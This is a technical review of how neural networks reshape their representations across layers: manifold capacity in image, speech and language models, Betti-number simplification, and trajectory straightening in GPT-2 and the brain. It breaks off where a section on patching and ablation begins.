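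Nearly all of this effect comes from training. Capacity hardly improved through the layers of an untrained AlexNet. In the trained network, it stayed constant across layers when Cohen and colleagues assigned images to classes at random. Correlations between the manifolds' centres also fell only in the trained network. Randomising the centres increased capacity, especially in the early layers, where these correlations were highest.

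A single operation often improves one quantity but worsens another. The ReLU function usually reduces radius and centre correlation but raises dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, reduces radius and dimension but usually raises centre correlation. A sequence of convolution, ReLU and pooling with trained weights tends to reduce all three.

An ImageNet class is a set of separate photographs, so Cohen and colleagues also built smooth manifolds by gradually shifting or shearing a single image along one or two axes. For the largest shifts and shears, capacity grew almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. The first convolutional layer sharply reduced the effective dimension of the shifted images, probably because it averages out small changes in position.

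### Speech networks

In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to recognise words and tested it on 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. Word capacity rose in the later layers as radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. The same architecture did not untangle words when trained to identify speakers instead. In the network trained on words, the differences between speakers faded, which is consistent with the network discarding information irrelevant to its task.

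Deep Speech 2 also made words more separable, even though it learns to output characters and never receives word labels. In its final layers, words were much more separable than phonemes and had a clearly lower effective dimension.

During training, each word's manifold shrank, but the participation ratio of all the states together grew as the manifolds' centres spread out in different directions.

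### Language models

Mamou and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, applied the method to BERT, which learns by predicting words replaced by a mask token, and to four similar models. They grouped BERT's hidden states by word, part of speech, type of named entity and other categories, with 50 examples of each.

At masked positions, capacity rose from layer to layer, while radius, dimension and centre correlation all fell. The study doesn't measure how much each of the three contributed to the rise. At unmasked positions, capacity fell and the other three measures rose. The input there includes the word's own embedding, so words are most separable at the start and become less so as each layer mixes in context. Untangling in a language model therefore depends on whether the category has to be inferred from context or is already given in the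 input.

The results for unmasked words seem to contradict earlier work, in which linear probes identified parts of speech more accurately in later layers. Mamou and colleagues reproduced that rise when they trained the probe on 80% of the data, but accuracy fell with depth when they trained it on 10%. They attribute this to the uses of a single word, such as noun and verb, moving apart while the parts of speech as a whole become more entangled. A probe trained on enough examples can learn the separate pattern for each word. For words with at least three possible parts of speech, capacity did rise, most strongly in the middle layers.

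These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the use of capacity theory on large language models "nascent". It tracks how separability changes as a model reasons.

### Separating arbitrary groups

A network can also separate groups whose members have nothing in common. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG-16 on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100 after randomly reassigning half of the labels. With 50 images per class, the lowest possible capacity was 2/50 = 0.04.

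When accuracy on new images peaked, the mislabeled images were still near this minimum if grouped by their false labels. Grouped by their true labels, they became more separable with depth, even though the network was training on the false labels. By the end of training, the network had memorised the false labels. In the last few convolutional layers, the false groups had become separable, with sharply lower radius and dimension, and the true groups had become more tangled. Earlier layers had hardly changed. Resetting late layers to their weights from before memorisation improved accuracy on new images again.

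High capacity on training images is therefore not evidence that a network has found natural categories. The study also varied the size of the network. As size increased, accuracy on new images first worsened and then improved. The effective dimension rose and fell along with this pattern, but the radius and the centre correlation did not.

### Kinds of feature learning

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) use capacity to measure how much a network's features change during training. In "lazy" learning, a network fits the task while its weights barely change. In "rich" learning, it develops new features, as the networks with small initial weights did in Brandon and colleagues' experiments. Chou and colleagues controlled how rich the learning was by scaling the network's output, then measured capacity in the last layer on test images. In a VGG-11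 network trained on ten classes of photographs, accuracy improved under both kinds of learning, but the change in capacity reflected how rich the learning was. They report that capacity reflects richness better than conventional measures, such as the change in weights.

Networks can reach the same capacity with different combinations of radius and dimension. Classes with radius 1 and dimension 20 have a capacity of 0.1 under the formula (1 + R⁻²)/D, and so do classes with radius 0.58 and dimension 40. Chou and colleagues therefore track each measure separately and find distinct stages of training and distinct strategies among networks that would all count as rich. Their framework, called GLUE, also measures how the directions of variation within different classes line up. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that GLUE estimates capacity from the data at hand, whereas the original theory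 assumes infinitely many neurons and manifolds. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) applies the GLUE measures to networks that fail to generalise.

### Training for capacity

The usual calculation of capacity is too slow to run at every training step. In *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023) simplified it by treating each manifold as an ellipsoid. Capacity then depends on R√D, which equals the sum of the ellipsoid's spreads along its axes. Each manifold consists of randomly altered copies of one image, so the method needs no labels.

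The network scales each copy's state to length 1 and averages the states for each image. Training then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of averages. This norm is large when the copies of each image have similar states, which makes the averages long, and when the averages of different images are perpendicular. With two images, the maximum is 2. The norm is only 1.41 if the two copies of each image have perpendicular states, or if both images have the same state.

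A linear classifier on the features of a network trained with eight copies of each image reached 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the best competing method. Compressing the variation among copies of each image and spreading different images apart was enough to make object classes separable. But other objectives worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that capacity is a uniquely good objective.

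### Does higher capacity mean flatter manifolds?

Capacity depends only on the convex hull of each class, so it does not measure curvature, even though the word "untangling" suggests crumpled sheets being smoothed out. A circle has the same hull as the flat disc inside it, so both have the same capacity, 0.67 for a radius of 1. Shrinking the circle to a radius of 0.1 raises its capacity to about 1.65 and makes it curve ten times as sharply. A layer that only shrinks its class manifolds therefore increases both capacity and extrinsic curvature.

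A lower effective dimension doesn't prove flattening either, because effective dimension also depends on the manifold's size. Chung and colleagues studied closed curves that ripple through many directions, like the six-coordinate curve from the first section. By their formula, a curve that spans 20 linear dimensions has an effective dimension of roughly 6 when it is small, and this approaches 20 when the curve is large compared with its distance from the origin. The curve's shape stays the same, and its intrinsic dimension is always 1. A curve that ripples through fewer directions does have a lower effective dimension, so the drop in AlexNet could partly reflect less bending, but confirming this would take a separate measurement of curvature.

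The measured dimension also depends on the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues show that a class of M random points has an effective dimension of about 0.73M and a radius of about 1.46. For 100 images, the dimension would be about 73, and both values are close to those for AlexNet's pixels. The high dimension at the pixel layer therefore reflects the number of images more than the shape of a class, since 1,000 random points would have given about 730. Comparisons between layers are still valid if the images are the same, but the figures are not estimates of intrinsic dimension.

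Capacity also concerns random labelings, while most classifiers only have to separate one class from the rest. If 100 points are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 99, but lines can produce only 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labelings. Similarly, placing all animals close together lowers capacity for random labelings but helps a network tell animals from vehicles. Chung and colleagues extended the theory to labelings in which only a small fraction f of the classes is positive. For points, capacity then grows roughly as 1/(f |ln f|). Capacity for manifolds grows in the same way only if fR² is far below 1.

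Random labels are an especially poor test for ordered quantities. In BERT, a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence became less separable from layer to layer at masked positions, an exception to the trend. If the model places neighbouring depths side by side, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, a linear readout would fail on most random labelings of the depths even though it could recover the depth itself. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) adapts capacity theory to such cases by replacing the random labels with continuous values that the readout must match within a chosen error.

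## Do successive layers simplify the topology of the data?

A circle and the flat disc inside it have the same manifold capacity but different topology. Topology covers the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent, as long as nothing tears or sticks together. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argue in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* that a trained classifier works by simplifying the topology of each class, layer by layer, until the class is a single piece without holes.

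### Betti numbers and persistent homology

Betti numbers count the pieces and holes of a shape. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ is the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and β₂ is the number of enclosed hollows. A circle has Betti numbers (1, 1) and a filled circle has (1, 0), as *Neural Persistence* (2018) notes. A hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1). The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), because one loop runs around the hole and another around the tube. A homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, leaves these numbers unchanged.

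A finite sample is a set of separate points, so researchers estimate the Betti numbers of the underlying shape with persistent homology. This method joins all points within a set distance of each other, fills in every triangle whose corners are joined (and likewise in higher dimensions), and repeats this at larger and larger distances. For example, 12 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 count as 12 pieces until the distance reaches 0.52, when neighbours join into a ring. The loop lasts until the distance reaches 1.73, when triangles large enough to cover the centre fill it in. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the shape, while brief ones are more likely to result from which points were sampled.

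### Two linked rings

Suppose that one class of inputs forms a ring in three-dimensional space, and the other forms a second ring that passes through the first, like two links of a chain. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) describes such cases with the linking number, which counts how many times one curve winds through another. For these rings it is 1 or −1, depending on the direction assigned to each ring. For two rings on opposite sides of a plane it is 0, because each could shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other.

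A layer with three neurons, invertible weights and the tanh function is a homeomorphism, so it cannot separate the two linked rings. If it did, one ring could shrink to a point without touching the other. The layer's inverse would then turn this into a way to shrink the original ring without touching the other, which is impossible because the rings are linked. Adding more layers of this kind doesn't help, because each one can change only the sign of the linking number. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014) gives a two-dimensional version of the problem, a disc inside a ring, which a network can classify only if some layer has at least three neurons.

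A network can separate the linked rings by computing a fourth coordinate that is 1 on one ring and 0 on the other. A flat boundary then separates the classes, and both rings stay intact, each with Betti numbers (1, 1) as before. Linking depends on how the two classes sit in the surrounding space, which the Betti numbers of each class don't measure. A wide enough classifier therefore never has to reduce the Betti numbers of its classes, though training may still lead it to do so.

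### Betti numbers across the layers of trained classifiers

Naitzat and colleagues built three data sets with known Betti numbers. In each, the two classes are entangled.

| Data set | First class | Betti numbers | Second class | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | 9 discs | (9, 0) | A larger disc with 9 holes that hold the discs | (1, 9) |
| D-II | 9 solid rings | (9, 9, 0) | 9 solid rings, each linked with one of the first | (9, 9, 0) |
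| D-III | 9 hollow spheres | (9, 0, 9) | A larger sphere around each and a ball inside each | (18, 0, 9) |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design, most of them 15 neurons wide, with four to ten layers. They kept only networks that correctly classified every training point and about 99.99% of new points.

Layers can stretch distances by very different amounts, so Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours (14 in D-I and 35 in the other datasets) and measured distance in steps along these links. They then joined points at most two steps apart. These settings gave the correct Betti numbers for the input, and they used the same settings for every layer.

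The Betti numbers fell through the layers in all three data sets, nearly always to the values for a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU, more slowly with leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero), and slowest with tanh, where they sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the reduction happened in the last layers.

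Naitzat and colleagues then used four real data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), radio signals from pulsars and other sources, measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, and electric currents in faulty motors. The networks had ten layers of ten neurons and classified 95 to 98% of new examples correctly. Since the true Betti numbers were unknown, the researchers computed persistent homology at every layer. For images of the digit zero, the sum β₀ + β₁ + β₂ changed as follows:

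| Function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 356 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 182 | 16 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 106 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
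| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

How much the topology simplifies depends almost entirely on the scale. With ReLU, the sum falls from 525 to 1 at the smallest scale and from 6 to 1 at the middle one. At the largest scale there is nothing to simplify. Nobody knows which scale is right for handwritten zeros, and most of the 525 features at the smallest scale probably come from gaps in the sample.

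There is also some disagreement about where the simplification happens. Naitzat and colleagues conclude that the first layers mainly change geometry and that topology changes later, and the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) repeats that conclusion. But at the smallest scale in the table, the first ReLU layer alone removes more than half of the features.

### Folding and collapse

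Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's advantage to its ability to merge points. A layer can shift a complicated part of a class into the negative range, where ReLU collapses it to a single point. Two ReLU neurons can also fold a coordinate at zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Folding both coordinates of a plane turns two concentric circles into two quarter-circles, which a straight line can separate.

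In exact arithmetic, tanh never gives two different inputs the same output. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the topological simplification in tanh networks to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 for every x above about 9.

Ren and Lim prove that a ReLU network with three neurons per layer can never make two linked rings separable, however deep it is, even though ReLU can collapse different points into one. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if every point slides in a straight line to its new position, the rings cannot pass through each other on the way unless they also touch at the end. Flattening the space onto a plane doesn't make them separable either, because linked rings always cross when flattened.

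In Ren and Lim's experiments with slightly thickened rings, three-neuron ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy on held-out points. The best networks with residual connections reached 100%. A residual connection makes folding possible without extra width, because x + 2ReLU(−x) also equals |x|. Networks with GELU, which is common in transformers and falls slightly before it rises, also reached 100%. The limit doesn't apply to most of Naitzat and colleagues' networks, which were much wider than the two or three dimensions of their synthetic data.

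Ren and Lim also detected linked loops between classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, but only after projecting the images to three dimensions. A projection can create links that don't exist in the original space, where loops can always be pulled apart.

### Real mergers or small gaps?

The results for tanh suggest that persistent homology may be detecting changes in geometry. In these networks, every hidden layer is at least as wide as the one before, and square weight matrices are almost always invertible after training. Betti numbers should therefore stay the same until the final two-neuron layer, apart from rounding effects, but the measured values fall earlier.

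Rounding is one explanation for the fall in β₀, but an invertible network can also shrink the gap between two groups of points until it is smaller than the spacing within them. A single link across the gap then lowers β₀ by one, although the groups have not merged. Repeating the experiment at higher numerical precision would show how much of the fall comes from rounding.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) computes the topology of ReLU networks' representations without measuring distances between hidden states. A ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra and applies one linear map plus a shift within each. It can therefore merge inputs only by flattening a polyhedron, which was rare in Beshkov's tests, or by mapping two polyhedra onto overlapping regions. Beshkov computed the overlaps exactly with linear programming, glued together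 the inputs that the network maps to the same point, and computed the Betti numbers of the result.

He reran the three synthetic experiments with 7,500 to 8,000 points each. Persistent homology again showed the Betti numbers falling rapidly, but exact gluing showed them falling more slowly in all three. He concludes that networks may at first only twist the classes so that they appear to lose pieces and holes, while the actual topology changes more gradually.

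His method checks only polyhedra that contain data points, so it misses some mergers and can make the fall look too slow. But it also treats every point in those polyhedra as a possible input, so it can count mergers with points that don't belong to the data. The timing of the real changes is therefore still uncertain. Tiny holes hardly matter for classification, because a flat boundary can separate two tight clusters with or without them.

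Sparse samples are a further problem. A theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger guarantees the correct Betti numbers if every point of the manifold has a sampled point within about 0.39 times the manifold's reach. Naitzat and colleagues had 2,600 to 11,250 points for shapes of two or three dimensions, which was enough at the input. But layers that add sharp bends reduce the reach, so the same sample may be too sparse in later layers. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the condition would require at least 2.7 billion points. Fewer might be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but no study of language models has used close to that many.

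*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the disc experiment with networks whose layers exchange signals in both directions until they settle. β₀ fell in these networks too, but on average 3.6 layers later than in matched feedforward networks. Designs that simplified later reconstructed inputs better, which makes sense if merging pieces discards information. This study, too, joins points through a neighbour graph, so shrinking gaps could explain its results as well. Its measure of timing also does not account for any later rise in β₀.

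### Loops in language models

Studies of language models don't show the same steady simplification from layer to layer. Collapsing inputs into a few pieces would also help these models less, since they predict one of tens of thousands of tokens instead of choosing between two classes.

In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) looked for holes in the set of token states from a single sentence. Their score adds 0.69 for each loop, 1.10 for each hollow and more for holes of higher dimension. In all six layers of Pythia 70M, the average score dropped early in training and then stayed below 2, the equivalent of fewer than three loops. In LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads one token at a time, the score of the hidden states rose to the mid-teens.

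Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformer states fill a solid ball. But a sentence typically has only a few dozen tokens, and points in hundreds of dimensions are often nearly equidistant. Equidistant points all join at the same distance, so they show no loops, whatever shape they come from. The contrast with LSTMs is more informative, because the sentences used to test them are just as short.

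In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) followed loops from layer to layer in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They took the last token's state from each of 500 prompts and linked each state to its four nearest neighbours. Many short-lived loops appeared in the early layers, while the longest-lasting loops tended to form in the middle layers. The number of new loops rose sharply in the last two or three layers, the opposite of what happens in Naitzat and colleagues' classifiers.

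These loops are weak evidence of holes in an underlying manifold. If each of 500 points has at least four links, the graph has at least 1,000 links, while 499 are enough to connect all the points. The graph therefore has at least 501 independent loops before any triangles are filled in, even if the points come from a solid ball, which has no holes. Gardinazzi and colleagues instead interpret the loops as a record of how prompts change neighbours, which this method can measure. On that reading, the model rearranges the prompts heavily in the first and last layers.

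Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, studied changes during fine-tuning instead of across layers, using 750 prompts and four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One of their measures, persistence entropy, is highest when all pieces last equally long before joining others. Every sample starts with one piece per prompt, so the measure describes how even the gaps between prompts are, not how many pieces the underlying shape has. Persistence entropy fell in the three base models, which means the gaps became less even, as they would if the prompts formed clusters. It rose in Phi-3, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

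## Do the paths traced by video frames and text become straighter inside a network?

Betti numbers and manifold capacity don't depend on the order of the inputs, but order matters in a video or a sentence. The straightening hypothesis is that brains and some networks transform their input so that successive frames or words trace a straighter path, because a straight path is easier to predict.

Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, hypothesize that the visual system straightens the path traced by successive video frames to make prediction easier. In pixel values, this path is complicated and hard to extrapolate. If the path is straight, the visual system can predict the next point by continuing in the same direction. *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty* (2015) had already described networks trained to predict video frames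 by extrapolating in this way. At constant speed, the predicted next state is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the current state and xₜ₋₁ is the previous one.

### Turning angles and their baseline

Most studies measure straightness by the turning angle, the angle between one step, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the next, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ. It is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it reverses. Researchers average it over a whole video or sentence.

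A random path has an average turning angle of about 120 degrees. Suppose that three successive states are independent random vectors with N coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance s². If N is large, each state has a squared length of about Ns², and different states are nearly perpendicular. Each step is the difference between two successive states, so its squared length is about 2Ns². The middle state is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so the dot product of the steps is about −Ns². The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about −½, which gives an angle of about 120 degrees. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, simulated 8,408 such paths in 1,600 dimensions and found an average of 119.99 degrees.

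In a random walk, where the steps rather than the states are independent, the average angle is 90 degrees. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derive a formula that connects the two cases. If each state is φ times the previous one plus fresh random noise, the expected angle is arccos((φ − 1)/2), which falls from 120 to 90 degrees as φ rises from 0 to 1. Slower change therefore lowers the angle, even though the path never tends to continue in the same direction.

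If all steps have length L and the path turns by an angle θ, constant-speed extrapolation misses the next state by 2L sin(θ/2). Predicting no movement misses by L, so extrapolation is better only if θ is below 60 degrees. At 110 degrees, extrapolation misses by 1.64L.

Menger curvature, another measure, is one divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. For steps of equal length L and a turning angle θ, it is 2 sin(θ/2)/L. Like other extrinsic curvatures, it halves if a layer doubles the length of every state, whereas the turning angles stay the same. Sampling a smooth curve more finely reduces the turning angles. For example, 12 points spaced evenly around a circle give turning angles of 30 degrees and 24 points give 15, but the Menger curvature is the same for both. Turning angles are therefore comparable only between paths sampled at the same rate.

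### Videos in brains and image networks

In earlier perceptual experiments, Hénaff and colleagues had found that people's internal representations of natural videos follow straighter paths than the pixels do. For the 2021 study, they recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. They showed the frames in random order and then put the responses in video order, so memory of preceding frames cannot explain the result. The typical path was 9.9 degrees straighter than it would have been if the neurons had preserved the pixels' curvature. The effect varied widely, and only 23 of 127 recordings were significantly straighter when tested individually.

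Artificial videos that fade from the first frame to the last are straight lines in pixel space by construction. They became more curved, typically by 24 degrees. Hénaff and colleagues take this as a sign that the visual system is adapted to natural videos, but almost any nonlinear processing would bend these lines.

Image classifiers usually do not straighten natural videos. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found that videos followed more curved paths in the outputs of standard convolutional networks and vision transformers than in the pixels. The paths were straighter than in the pixels for most classifiers with adversarial training. This training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small alterations designed to fool it. It doesn't involve predicting the future, so a network can learn straighter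 paths without being trained to predict. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) also studied straightening in adversarially trained networks.

Training a network to predict does not guarantee straight paths either. Harrington and colleagues report that the effect of adversarial training does not extend to networks that predict video frames, and they consider straight representations unfavourable for such networks. *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty* gives a reason why accurate prediction need not produce straight paths. The decoder can turn many different states into the same image, so the predicted image can be right even if the extrapolated state is far from the actual one.

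Straight paths can still be useful for prediction. *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences* (2024) trained a network to straighten the paths of image sequences. A separate decoder could then turn linearly extrapolated states into accurate pictures of future frames. This shows that linear extrapolation can work in a network trained to straighten paths, but not that other networks use it.

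### Sentences in GPT-2

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured turning angles for 8,408 sentences in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. The average was about 120 degrees in the first layer, fell to roughly 110 in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. An untrained copy showed no systematic change. The paths that sentences trace in the trained model are straighter than a random sequence of states, but they still turn back on themselves more than a random walk does.

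Among five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the larger ones straightened sentences more. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained copies of the smallest standard GPT-2 on different amounts of text. Training on a million words produced almost no straightening, while 10 million and 100 million words produced progressively more. Training on a billion words did not further reduce curvature relative to the first layer.

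They then gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven. From about the seventh layer on, the model's continuations were straighter than the human ones. They regard this as perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis, but the straightness could be a side effect of generating common phrases. The model generated the most probable token at each step, so its text was more predictable than human text, and more predictable human sentences are also slightly straighter. In the middle layers, the correlation between turning angle and surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) is at most about 0.2. However, the model's continuations were also straighter when it sampled from its 20 most probable tokens.

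### Longer contexts and other tasks

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, repeated the measurement in Gemma 2 27B with 600 passages from stories. The paths traced by the passages became straighter up to the middle layers and were straightest between layers 15 and 25. Shuffling the tokens within each passage greatly reduced the effect, so it depends on word order and not just on which words occur.

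Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether paths become straighter as the model learns from its context. They assigned 36 common words to the squares of a six-by-six grid and gave the model a random walk from square to square. Over as many as 1,024 tokens, the model learned to favour words from neighbouring squares. Short test walks were 0.75 standard deviations straighter late in the context than early on. Straightening increased even for transitions that the model had never encountered but could infer from the hidden grid. They report that Menger curvature gave the same result, but they first scaled every step to length 1. Menger curvature then equals 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between successive steps, so it does not independently confirm the result.

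The grid result is weak evidence for extrapolation, because one step of a random walk gives no information about the direction of the next. Away from the edges, the walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so the average turning angle is 90 degrees. If the model merely learned to give neighbouring squares similar states, as on a map, the average angle would still fall from 120 towards 90 degrees.

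The pattern changed when the context consisted of separate questions and answers. In one task, the model had to name the capitals of countries after seeing up to eight examples. With more examples, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became steadily straighter. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the straightness of the path through the answer did not change. With riddles, the path through the answer became markedly less straight when the prompt included eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that straightening occurs when the model continues a sequence, and that it uses other mechanisms to map questions to answers.

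### Does changing the angle change the model's uncertainty?

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational curvature modulates behavioral uncertainty in large language models*, provide the first causal evidence. For each token, they averaged the last three turning angles and compared this average with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, entropy tended to be higher when recent turns were sharper. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angles account for only about 2% of the variation. In Pythia, the correlation appeared at about the same point in training as the straightening.

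King and colleagues then shifted single states in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the next step and let the model continue from there. Within the plane of the two most recent steps, shifts that sharpened the turn tended to raise the entropy. Shifts along the main directions of the passage's own steps had a similar but weaker effect. Angle and entropy had no reliable relationship when the shifts were in random directions or along the main PCA directions of the activation cloud.

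The random shifts are a poor control. For small shifts, the turning angle depends almost entirely on movement within the plane of the two steps. If the steps are equally long, a shift within the plane can change the angle by 11 degrees, while a random shift in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions typically changes it by less than one degree. The part of the random shift outside the plane can affect the entropy and hide any effect of the angle. King and colleagues reweighted the results so that the changes in curvature had similar sizes, but this does not remove the effects of movement outside the plane.

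The consistent effect within the plane is more informative, but it does not prove that the model responds to the angle. A shift in that plane also moves the current state towards or away from the states of the preceding words, which could affect the prediction directly. A stricter experiment would produce the same change in angle by shifting the state of the token two positions earlier instead of the current one. If the model extrapolates from its recent path, the entropy should change in the same way.

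King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, penalizing large turning angles in two middle layers of some models and rewarding them in others. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on three datasets, meaning their predictions were slightly more confident, and the more tangled models had higher entropy on two of the three. But all of them predicted held-out text about equally well. If the models relied on straight paths to predict, straightening the paths should have improved their predictions.

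This result doesn't rule out a benefit in other settings. The models were small, and penalties at other layers made prediction worse. King and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which a related penalty let language models learn more from the same amount of data.

### Human listening and reading

Xu and colleagues looked for straightening in brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Angles computed directly from the scans showed no difference between lower and higher language areas, probably because noise dominated them, so the researchers estimated how slowly each area's activity changed and used their formula to convert this to an angle. By this measure, paths in the prefrontal cortex were typically 3.3 degrees straighter than in the auditory cortex. Since this angle depends only on the rate of change, the result shows that activity changes more slowly in higher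 areas, which other studies had already found.

Their results for WavLM, a network trained on recorded speech, are stronger because they could measure its angles directly. The average angle fell by about 40 degrees across the layers of the trained network but not in an untrained copy. The drop was smaller for reversed speech and smallest for white noise. The formula underestimated the drop for natural speech, so the kind of slow change it describes does not account for all of the straightening.

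Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested whether people read more slowly when a word takes a language model's state off its recent path. He fitted a line to the states of the previous three words in a middle layer of GPT-2 and measured how far the next state lay from the extrapolated point. This error was almost unrelated to surprisal (correlation 0.04), and it predicted reading times on ten stories even after accounting for surprisal. The effect was small. Compared with unsurprising words with a low error, unsurprising words with a high error took about 0.8% longer to read, and surprising words with a low error took about 4% longer.

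Barenholtz also measured how well the fitted line's direction matched the next step. The absolute cosine between them was 0.44, which he compares with 0.03 for unrelated random vectors. But the line and the next step share a state, as the two steps in a turning angle do. For independent states, the earlier calculation gives a cosine of −½, or 0.5 in absolute value, so the 0.44 is no evidence that the path keeps its direction. One word later, when there is no shared state, the value was only 0.10. Barenholtz concludes that the model does not use the trajectory for its own predictions and in effect recomputes its state at every word.

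*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) examines sentence boundaries in the same stories. In the last layer of Qwen3 4B, the path was straightest at the final word of a sentence, where people read most slowly. The model's surprisal peaked at the start of the next sentence, so straightness in this layer does not simply indicate that the next word is easy to predict. This does not directly contradict King and colleagues' result. They used middle layers and only the steps leading up to the current token, while He and colleagues' angle at a sentence's final word also includes the step into the next sentence.

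### Extrapolation or slow change?

Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge two explanations for their results. Training on prediction may favour states that can be extrapolated, or it may favour keeping track of the topic and other slowly changing context, which makes paths straighter as a by-product. By Xu and colleagues' formula, φ = 0.32 is enough to produce GPT-2 XL's average of about 110 degrees. In a process with this φ, the best prediction of the next state lies part of the way from the current state back to the mean, and knowing the previous step doesn't improve it.

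Two other results from Hosseini and Fedorenko fit the second explanation. Removing attention in the early layers of GPT-2 XL reduced straightening more than removing other components. Attention gives neighbouring tokens information from the same earlier words, which should make their states more alike. However, a model would also need attention to extrapolate from earlier states. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, also straightened sentences in its later layers, so straightening does not require next-word prediction.

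An average of 110 degrees is also compatible with extrapolation in a small part of the activation space. The average angle would be 110 degrees if about 10% of each step's squared length came from steady straight-line movement and the rest from differences between independent states. According to King and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues split each hidden state into a predictable part and a new part. The predictable part follows a smooth path, and editing it changes the model's next-token predictions.

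The average angle cannot distinguish these possibilities, but other measurements could. Hosseini and Fedorenko propose training models on artificial sequences in which the next element depends on either a short or a long context. If straightening appeared even with short contexts, that would favour extrapolation. A simpler test in existing models would be to predict the next state by linear regression, first from the current state alone and then from the current and previous states. If extrapolation matters, adding the previous state should clearly improve the prediction.

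## Do patching and ablation create states the model never reaches?

King and colleagues moved hidden states and measured the effect on the output. Interventions like this are the main evidence that a model uses a representation. But a moved state may be one that no input produces, and the response to it may then be weak evidence of how the model handles real inputs.

The two most common interventions are patching and ablation. In patching, a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces some of its activations with their values from a run on another input. For example, the researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace one layer's output with its output for "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that layer's output probably carries information about the landmark. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with a value that carries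 no information about the input, then measures how much worse the model performs.

### Which value should replace the original?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several replacement values:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, chosen at random.
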